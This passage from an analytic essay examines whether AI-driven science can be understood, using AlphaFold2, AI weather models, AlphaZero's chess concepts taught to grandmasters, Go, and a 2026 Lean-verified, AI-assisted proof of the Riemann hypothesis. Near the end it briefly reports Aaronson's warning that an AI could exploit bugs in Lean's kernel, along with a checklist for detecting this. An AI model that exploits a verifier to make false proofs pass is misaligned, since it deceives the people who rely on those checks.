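The argument works less well for folding itself. A defender of Sullivan could say, and it seems right, that link uncertainty is still high here because nobody has shown that the patterns AlphaFold2 uses correspond to the causes of folding. But showing this would first require finding out what the patterns are, which the network's opacity makes difficult. Sullivan has since written that what matters is the abstract features a model relies on, not the inner details of how it works, but identifying those features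 in AlphaFold2 requires at least some study of the inner details. More successful predictions would not be enough, because a network could predict every shape correctly from evolutionary traces alone.

### Duede on discovery and justification

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Eamon Duede, then a philosopher at the University of Chicago, separates how scientists arrive at an idea from how they justify it. Duede argues that scientists can safely take ideas from an opaque network as long as they justify the results in some other way. In one of the paper's two cases, mathematicians used a network to find a relationship between properties of knots and then proved that the relationship holds.

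In the other case, researchers trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. They compared its forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists could use these quantities to improve their theory and test it without relying on the network. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo later matched the network's accuracy with a formula that had only two adjustable numbers, so a much more transparent method could have provided the same good lead.

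Crystallographers follow Duede's recommendation when they start from AlphaFold2's prediction and check the result against their own measurements. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, explain why this is worth doing even when the prediction might be wrong. They treat the decision to investigate an idea as a comparison of its expected scientific value with its expected cost. Suppose confirming how a drug binds to a protein would be worth 100 units to a laboratory, the experiment costs 30, and a failed experiment is worth nothing. If the idea has a 20 per cent chance of being right, the expected gain is 20 − 30, or −10. If a predicted structure raises the chance to 50 per cent, the expected gain is 50 − 30, or 20. They also warn that easily obtained predictions can make ideas seem more worth pursuing than they are.

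Nobody will check hundreds of millions of structures one by one, and many biologists will treat a prediction from the database as a finding. Duede cites protein folding as a field where opacity makes claims harder to justify, and argues that past accuracy alone is usually not enough to meet a scientific discipline's standards.

This seems too strict for ordinary single proteins. Durán and Formanek hold that people can justifiably believe a computer's output if the method is reliable, and that tests, a record of success and expert knowledge can all show that it is. AlphaFold2 passed a blind test, and its own estimates of accuracy matched its actual accuracy fairly well across 10,795 newer protein chains. A biologist has good reason to rely on a confident prediction for a protein with many known relatives. Duede's caution is more appropriate for an antibody attached to its target or a protein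 with few known relatives, where even good methods have often failed and only an experiment can show whether a prediction is right.

### Weather forecasts and known equations

Meteorologists have known the main equations for the motion and temperature of the air since the nineteenth century, and forecasting centres have solved them by computer for decades. Even so, in February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a neural network, the AIFS, into regular service alongside its physical model. The centre said the network outperformed physics-based models by up to 20 per cent on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

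A network can therefore predict better than a program based on a well-understood theory. The physical model has to divide the atmosphere into boxes and approximate anything smaller, such as individual clouds, whereas the network learns directly how one state of the weather tends to follow another. The network still depends on physics, because the centre used a physical model to reconstruct the past weather the network learned from, and uses one to estimate the current state of the atmosphere before each forecast.

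The equations are most valuable in conditions that nobody has recorded. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that replaced part of the calculation in a climate model. It was very accurate in conditions like those in its training data, but it failed when the sea surface was more than 4°C warmer. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh says it failed because it did not represent convection, the rising and sinking of air that produces many clouds.

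## Chess ideas taught by AlphaZero to grandmasters

AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins without teaching biologists how proteins fold. DeepMind's game-playing programs offer a more direct test of whether people can learn a machine's unfamiliar ideas, because players can study a program's moves and then try to find similar ones in new positions.

The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished both Lee and the commentators. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) reports that AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. But one surprising move is not a concept, because a player who had learned the concept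 behind move 37 would also recognise other positions where it applies.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this kind of learning in chess. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human by learning only from games against itself. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), adds the exact puzzle scores.

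### What only the machine represents

Schut and colleagues depict human knowledge and what the machine represents as two overlapping circles, H and M. The overlap includes familiar ideas such as the value of a queen. The idea of a practical chance lies in H but outside M. One grandmaster objected when AlphaZero forced a draw in a position where a human would have kept playing and hoped for a mistake. AlphaZero calculates as if its opponent were equally strong, so it has no basis for choosing a draw that is difficult for the opponent over an easy one.

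The researchers were interested in M − H, which is what the machine represents but humans do not. They place move 37 there. They excluded anything AlphaZero achieves purely by calculating faster. Because H includes only what people currently represent, M − H could contain both concepts that players could learn and concepts that are opaque in principle. The experiment tested whether grandmasters could learn some of the concepts in M − H.

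### Finding a concept without a name

AlphaZero consists of a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search, which uses the network to explore how the game might continue. The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to another list, v, and that

v·z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …

measures how strongly the concept is present. Geometrically, v is a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers.

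To find v without human labels, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with a weaker one it had considered. They required v·z to be at least as high in the preferred continuation at every step. Among the lists that met this condition, they looked for a sparse one, with mostly zero entries. The following invented example uses only three numbers for each position.

| Step | Preferred continuation | Weaker continuation |
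|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 3, 4) |
| 2 | (3, 6, 1) | (3, 2, 0) |

The first number is the same in both continuations, and the third is higher in the preferred one only at step 2. The second number is higher in the preferred one at both steps, so v = (0, 1, 0) works, giving 5 against 3 at step 1 and 6 against 2 at step 2. In one of the layers the researchers searched, each position has 16,384 numbers instead of three. They also added weaker continuations that branched off later, which made v less likely to fit a coincidence.

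Schut and colleagues tested the method on strategic themes that players had already named. When they pushed the network's internal numbers in the direction of a theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme, so the directions affected its choice of moves. To find new concepts, they used positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker, earlier version chose different moves, because the final version must have learned its moves there late in training.

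### Two filters

Many of the directions were of no use, because they matched familiar concepts or applied to only one position. The researchers first filtered the candidates for *teachability*. For each candidate, they collected positions in which it fitted AlphaZero's plan. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the others. To check that the student had not improved just because it had a stronger teacher, they compared it with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

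The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, and did the same with positions from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' in 7,857. The researchers then tried to reconstruct each candidate v from the main directions in each collection:

novelty = error using grandmasters' games − error using AlphaZero's games.

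If the errors were 0.5 and 0.3, for example, the novelty would be 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive however many directions they used, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. At these rates, 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

Passing the novelty filter does not prove that a concept is new to people. The filter compares the positions that arise in games, and a grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

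### The grandmasters' scores

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each worked at home on three or four concepts, which the researchers never named or described. The players first had two hours to solve four puzzles per concept. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if the move matched AlphaZero's and the player's reasoning was sound.

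The journal version does not say which player got which score.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Percentages in the 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 to 44 |

The fourth player's final score of 44 per cent implies 7 puzzles solved out of 16, but the journal version gives 7 out of 15, or 47 per cent. Either way, that player solved one more puzzle than before. Together, the four players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent).

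Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant. A cruder check that counts only rises and falls is less decisive, because at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

### A bishop's detour

Players commonly value a queen at 9 points and a knight and bishop together at 6, so they avoid exchanging a queen for the other two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, tempting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen.

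The detour, which seems to waste time, gets the opponent to move a pawn and leave a weakness in front of their king. A few moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, then bring more pieces into play. This exchange leaves AlphaZero better, but it would be a losing exchange if the pawn had not moved.

The grandmaster called the detour "clever". The grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two. Another of the concept's puzzles had no detour, and its main surprise was a pawn advance that exposed AlphaZero's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that the connection between the two puzzles is not obvious. They describe the concept loosely as improving one's own pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses. The grandmaster may have learned to use a concept that nobody could define precisely.

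### The missing control group

The study had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's solutions in between, so the gains could have other causes. The players might have improved with practice, or they might have noticed that the answers tended to be quiet, strange-looking moves and started looking for such moves in every puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but argue that top players look for unusual ideas anyway.

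The final puzzles also differed from the first ones. The researchers divided the puzzles between the phases at random, which avoids deliberate bias but does not guarantee equal difficulty. Each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so one easy final puzzle could make it look as if a grandmaster had learned a concept, and could account for the fourth grandmaster's entire gain.

A larger study could have half the players start with one puzzle set and half with the other, and add a comparison group that studies AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The researchers used a similar comparison for the AI students, but world-class players have little time to spare. The researchers call their result a proof of concept.

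*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) did include a control group, although its task was much simpler than chess. The researchers asked 1,155 people to collect points by moving through networks. The best strategy, which people tend to avoid, was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players, and let each generation learn from recordings of the one before. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines that had already found the strategy.

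Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy of accepting losses now for bigger gains later. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, which started with machines, people in every later generation learned it, even though only the first of those generations could watch the machines directly. About 30 to 50 per cent of the people in each generation of the mixed populations also described it in writing. This is much better evidence that people can learn from a machine something they would rarely find alone. But unlike AlphaZero's concepts, this strategy can be stated in a sentence.

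### Why the sample cannot speak for the rest

Even a perfectly controlled version of the chess study could not show that people can learn everything in M − H. The 13 concepts had already passed a test of whether another AI could learn them, so their success rate is little evidence about the candidates that failed. The method could also find only concepts that the network represents as a single direction.

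A concept can fail the test without being too hard for people to understand. Some rejected candidates were probably noise. The student was also an earlier version of AlphaZero, so the concepts it learned easily may differ from those people learn easily.

If a grandmaster learned a concept, it had been opaque only because it was unfamiliar. Schut and colleagues also describe a concept that one player apparently did not learn, which was to value space on the board above extra pieces. The player found AlphaZero's move in the first phase but rejected its move in a similar puzzle in the third. They suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult and need more examples.

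They also think some concepts may be intrinsically hard for people because of the calculation they require. In one position, AlphaZero made a queen move that looked dangerous and was safe only because of a tactical reply several moves later. The grandmaster found the reply "quite hard to spot", but could follow it once AlphaZero had shown it. This difficulty is closer to opacity through size.

### Human concepts in the layers of a chess network

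Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report less encouraging results in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They studied a different network, an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search, and tested whether they could detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its internal numbers. In the early layers, their best methods distinguished positions with a concept from those without it up to 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

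Lomasov and colleagues also tried Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the main pieces, so memorised openings don't help. When they applied a test trained on ordinary chess to Chess960, its accuracy at recognising a well-placed knight fell from 84 to 72 per cent. They concluded that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers use increasingly "alien" representations.

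The evidence for alien concepts is indirect, because a human concept can fade from a network's late layers without an unfamiliar one replacing it. Those layers have to produce a move, and they may discard information about the centre once it is no longer needed, much as the networks trained on Othello lost information about parts of the board.

Human concepts do not show the same decline in AlphaZero. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of them can be read from its network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that one of these, the advantage of having both bishops, is clearest in the middle to late layers. Schut and colleagues used the same collection of strategic puzzles as Lomasov and colleagues, and the Schut group's directions for known themes passed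 about 90 per cent of the tests in AlphaZero's late layers. Their tests compared good and bad continuations, while Lomasov and colleagues compared different positions. Even so, human concepts may fade because of one network's design rather than as a general result of playing well.

### Putting an engine's ideas into words

Schut and colleagues taught by example partly to avoid having to describe the concepts. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) shows how difficult it is to describe an engine's ideas. The researchers had language models turn an engine's analysis into written advice. The advice helped other language models solve puzzles, and the researchers found it useful for people too. But the language models usually did better with the engine's raw analysis, and a list of relevant concepts without specific moves helped little. Cui and colleagues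 quote former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who said that people can still disagree with chess engines but can no longer explain why.

Press and Golubev asked language models to express chess ideas as small computer programs that answer yes or no for any position. A good idea should be true after the engine's best move, false after a weaker one, and false in similar positions where the player has since thrown the advantage away. Each idea's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups of positions.

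When the researchers asked Anthropic's Fable 5 for ideas, it scored 3.1 per cent. One of its ideas only checked whether the two queens were on particular squares. When it could propose ideas repeatedly and test them on 200,000 positions, its score rose to 29.6 per cent, the best of the eight models. Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations from this method 60 per cent of the time, but the uncertainty range included no preference. People can state all of these ideas, and Press and Golubev do not claim that the ideas match the engine's own reasoning. The low scores show that it is hard to explain even a modest advantage with a few general ideas.

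### Go after move 37

Go players have had a decade to learn from programs like AlphaGo. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that found human play had improved as players broke away from traditional strategies. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examined professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the outcome in each part of the board depended on the others. This dependence is low when players settle one fight before starting the next.

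The figure was fairly stable until 2007, began rising after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high since. Professionals now play more like the engines. AlphaGo cannot be the only cause, because the rise began eight years before its match with Lee, when weaker Go programs were already improving. There is also no comparison group of professionals who never studied with AI.

Cerioli and colleagues found that people make more errors as unresolved fights accumulate, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have apparently learned to enter more complicated positions than their predecessors, but they still cannot calculate them as well as a machine.

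## Computer-checked proofs too long to read

A theorem that follows from the axioms of mathematics holds in every case it covers, whereas a prediction can fail. A proof usually also shows why the theorem is true. In November 2026, however, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, before they knew why it was true. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The neuroscientist Tony Zador suggests in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that this may be the mathematical version of prediction without understanding.

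### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first faced a similar problem in 1976, with the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and nobody found the mistake in it for 11 years.

Kempe's strategy was sound. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one of these with the fewest countries. If one of its countries has only three neighbours, shrinking that country to nothing gives a smaller map, for which four colours are enough. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, so the fourth is free. Four colours are then enough for the original map too, which is a contradiction, so the smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement *reducible*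 if they can rule it out in this way.

Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. If exactly three countries meet at each corner, and k is a country's number of neighbours, the values of 6 − k for all the countries add up to 12, so at least one country has k less than 6. Kempe therefore only had to show that countries with up to five neighbours are reducible. He succeeded for up to four, but his argument for five was wrong.

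Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois replaced the troublesome case with a list of nearly 2,000 larger arrangements. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them, then used about 1,200 hours of computer time to check that every one was reducible, meaning that it could not appear in such a map. The largest arrangements were surrounded by a ring of 14 countries, which can be coloured with four colours in about 200,000 essentially different ways, so the check was too large for a person to follow.

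### Tymoczko and the surveyable proof

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepted the four-colour theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. Traditionally, a proof is convincing to mathematicians, formalisable in principle, and *surveyable*, meaning that a competent person can go through it from beginning to end. Appel and Haken's argument was not surveyable. Mathematicians believed the computer's part because they thought the computer was reliable, much as physicists trust a well-tested instrument. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly by experiment.

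Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians. One of them, Simon, is so brilliant that the others begin to accept his results even when they cannot check them, and "Simon says" becomes a normal step in Martian proofs. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" was the same kind of step. People have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have that Simon is, but both groups are relying on an authority.

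The philosopher Paul Teller replied that people survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, and that an argument nobody can survey may still be one. This seems right, and some proofs written by people are hardly easier to survey. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills well over 10,000 journal pages. But Tymoczko's point about evidence still holds, because people who cannot survey a proof have to trust something else.

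Later mathematicians reduced the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier had a proof-checking program verify the whole argument, including the computer's part. After fifty years, nobody has found a proof that a person could read through and check. The existing proof is only partly opaque, though, because a reader can learn its strategy in an afternoon. The rest is a very long list of similar cases.

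### How Lean checks a proof

Gonthier's program was a *proof assistant*, and the most popular one today is Lean. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede explain in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that ordinary proofs leave gaps for expert readers to fill and often contain small mistakes. A formal proof spells out every definition and inference, so a machine can check it without understanding it.

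Even simple facts take several steps. Write S(a) for the number after a, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1) and so on. Addition has two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is then

2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4,

where each equals sign applies a rule or a definition.

A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks such steps and rejects any that break the rules, whether a person or an AI system found them. Mathematicians have built Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems in Lean, so nobody has to start from the rules of addition for each proof.

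The kernel does not check whether a theorem means what people think it means. Someone could redefine "prime" in a distant file to make a famous conjecture trivially true. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that Buzzard had recommended asking about any AI-generated Lean proof. The first is whether the theorem, as written in Lean, means what mathematicians mean by it. The others are whether Lean can process the code without errors, whether the result it establishes is that theorem and not a different one, and whether it takes advantage of a bug in the kernel.

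### What the Riemann hypothesis states

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s, including those for which this sum has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½, so that they all lie on one straight line, the critical line.

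The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis in easier terms. Suppose that each whole number x above 1 had a chance of 1/ln x of being prime, independently of the others. There would then be about 78,627 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498, which is 129 fewer. If the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to n is never much larger than √n. Lowell Schoenfeld worked out a precise form of this limit in 1976, √n × ln n ÷ (8π), which is about 550 for a million.

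Mathematicians had strong numerical evidence for the hypothesis long before they had a proof. They had located more than 12 trillion zeros, all on the critical line. But numerical patterns among the primes can mislead. The estimate above is too high for every n that anyone has checked, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first n for which this happens probably has more than 300 digits.

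### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, the company's AI model. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which concerns primes in evenly spaced sequences, such as the numbers that end in 7.

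The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) announced "full confidence" in the proof. Buzzard's first question was the easiest to answer, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement the year before, so nobody could have tailored it to fit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent programs confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement.

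Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, separately used an independently written kernel to check all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

No paper accompanied the code. Alpöge had said in a footnote that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *« C'était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that he apologised three days later and called the number a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), reports instead that he had not made the pages up but considered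 them too long-winded to serve as a proof. People were unlikely to read a proof of either length. Alpöge also accepted that the Lean code was full of redundant material.

### Shorter versions

Reading the original code at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about eight years. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two much shorter versions that prove the same theorems, one compact and one meant to be readable by people. At the same pace, the compact version would take about 13 days and the readable one about 52. The readable version is four times as long as the compact one, so a shorter proof is not always easier to follow.

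Other people tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language, mostly with help from AI models. McBurnett lists several attempts, and *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages* (Lausson, 2026) describes one by a Google employee.

| Version | Length | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge, 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean | No explanation |
| Rubinstein, 22 November | 265 pages | Relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove |
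| Sernau and colleagues, 25 November | 300,000 lines of Lean (readable) or 76,000 (compact) | Still code |
| Jimmie Adriazola, by 30 November | 73 pages | Takes some steps on trust |
| Google employee, by 30 November | 43 pages | No mathematician had reviewed it |

The Lean check does not show that any of the prose is correct. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The three researchers found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not match the written proof published with it. A 43-page account of the Riemann proof could likewise contain mistakes or describe a different argument, even though the theorem is certainly true.

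### The quasi-Riemann proof

An earlier AI proof was much easier to understand. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. It shows that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the critical line, with real parts between 1/8 and 7/8.

The difference matters for counting primes. About 10³⁸ of the numbers up to 10⁴⁰ are prime. If we ignore smaller factors, the full hypothesis limits the error in estimating this count to around 10²⁰, and the weaker one limits it to around 10³⁵, which is still only about a thousandth of the total.

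Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that number theorists had unpacked the proof within 13 days of its announcement. It relied on hidden connections between old concepts, although they had long expected any such proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques were used in part of the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

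### Size or concepts

The first analyses of the full Riemann proof support the same conclusion. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote on the day the proof was released that it appeared to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program. Arithmetic geometry studies whole-number equations with geometrical tools, and the Langlands program is a web of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

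The proof is long partly because its code relies on nothing outside Mathlib. Whenever it uses a published theorem that Mathlib lacks, it has to include a proof of that theorem, where a human author would have cited it.

Zador used Claude to map five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another. Both figures were the highest of the five proofs. Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the steps automatically by the names of the files and of the results inside them. The method can show that a proof draws on many fields, but it would probably miss a new concept, because it has to assign every file to an existing field.

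Alpöge's own description of the argument, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, is more informative. The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how many solutions certain equations have in finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. For example, (x − 3)² is zero twice over at x = 3, so 3 is a zero of *multiplicity* 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if each solution is a zero of multiplicity m, there are at most D/m solutions. With D = 1,000 and m = 10, there are at most 100.

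Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude imitated differentiation with a chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

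Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old, so the main novelty seems to be combining them. Tao said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof seems to provide a new connection, although Alpöge also mentions new ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and it is too early to say how much they add.

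But length can be a sign of a missing concept. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi gave separate rules for equations such as x² + 10x = 39, x² + 21 = 10x and 3x + 4 = x², because he did not use negative numbers. With negative numbers, one formula solves all three. Alpöge suspects something similar about the Riemann hypothesis. In Stepanov's simpler setting, a single object, called H¹, ties all the zeros together. According to 自由時報, Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack its counterpart for ordinary whole numbers, and that the right framework would make the proof quite short.

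The Riemann proof is therefore hard to understand mainly because of its length. If Alpöge is right, it is long because it lacks a concept that neither people nor Claude has found, which is different from containing a concept that people cannot grasp. Nothing so far suggests that any part of it is impossible to understand in principle, and Sernau's team was able to shorten it more than 200 times within five days, which is evidence against this.

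### Answers and solutions

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) think that a proof people cannot understand leaves the problem unsolved. *After Math*, written about the Navier–Stokes result two months before the Riemann proof, distinguishes two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is a valid deduction that a machine can check. An *intelligible* proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use to make further progress. In the past, the two went together because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. With AI, a proof can now be logical without being intelligible. In their view, a Lean proof on its own provides an answer but not a solution, which has to be both.

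They support this with the Clay Mathematics Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem, for which it offers a million dollars. The institute wrote that a proof matters because it "gives not only certitude, but also understanding". It offers the same prize for the Riemann hypothesis, and has yet to decide whether Alpöge's proof qualifies. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from before AI, as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

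De Toffoli and Duede accept that an argument can also be intelligible without being correct. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians could read Masullo's proof and learn from it but could not rely on its conclusion, whereas they could rely on the conclusion of Alpöge's code but could not learn from reading it.

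Their essay on the Riemann proof also argues that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves. This argument is close to Tymoczko's worry about Simon, but it is less persuasive against Lean than it was against the computer programs of 1976. Anyone with enough computing power can run the checks instead of taking Claude's word, and they need to trust only a few small, independent programs that experts can read.

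Proof checkers can still be wrong. Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. But he points out that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. By this measure, the checkers are more reliable than human referees.

De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger argument about what a proof is for. A mathematician who knows only that 17 million lines of code are valid cannot say which steps were essential, or whether they would work on a different problem. But McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number fields, which are larger number systems containing the ordinary fractions. The extension depends on three published theorems that Axiom has yet to formalise. People working with AI can apparently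 build on a proof that mathematicians have barely begun to understand.

### Tao on digesting proofs

Tao (2026) treats understanding as a stage that comes after a proof is found. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a summer 2026 lecture, he starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and repeatedly adds what it leaves out. Someone has to verify a solution and explain it clearly, and other mathematicians then have to digest and accept it. Finally, it has to enter the textbooks, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest and the most valuable, and the one AI can do least to speed up.

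Proofs used to be scarce, so it made sense to reward whoever found one first. Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than anyone can verify, explain or absorb them, so he would give more credit to those later stages. In *If math is more than proof*, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson (2026) similarly proposes treating a new and compelling "motivated explanation" as an achievement comparable to proving an open problem.

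Tao thinks better writing will not be enough, because an explanation can also be too smooth. When authors find a step hard, they tend to slow down, apologise or change their notation, which shows readers where to pay attention. AI models often explain trivial points at length and new ones only briefly. As a young man, Tao learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling angrily through his papers and covering them with notes.

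Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, give another reason to want a proof with a clear strategy. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but readers who can see how the argument deals with each main difficulty can usually repair the mistake. Checking a proof in Lean removes most of the need for this protection against errors, but it does not show where else the argument might work, which a clear strategy can suggest.

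On 20 November, Tao listed three AI-assisted results in order of how well mathematicians had digested them. The first, on the Euler equations for fluids without friction, had a proof that people could read. The second, on the Navier–Stokes equations, had a rough paper with a recognisable strategy. The Riemann proof came last. Lean had checked all three, so the order did not reflect how certain they were.

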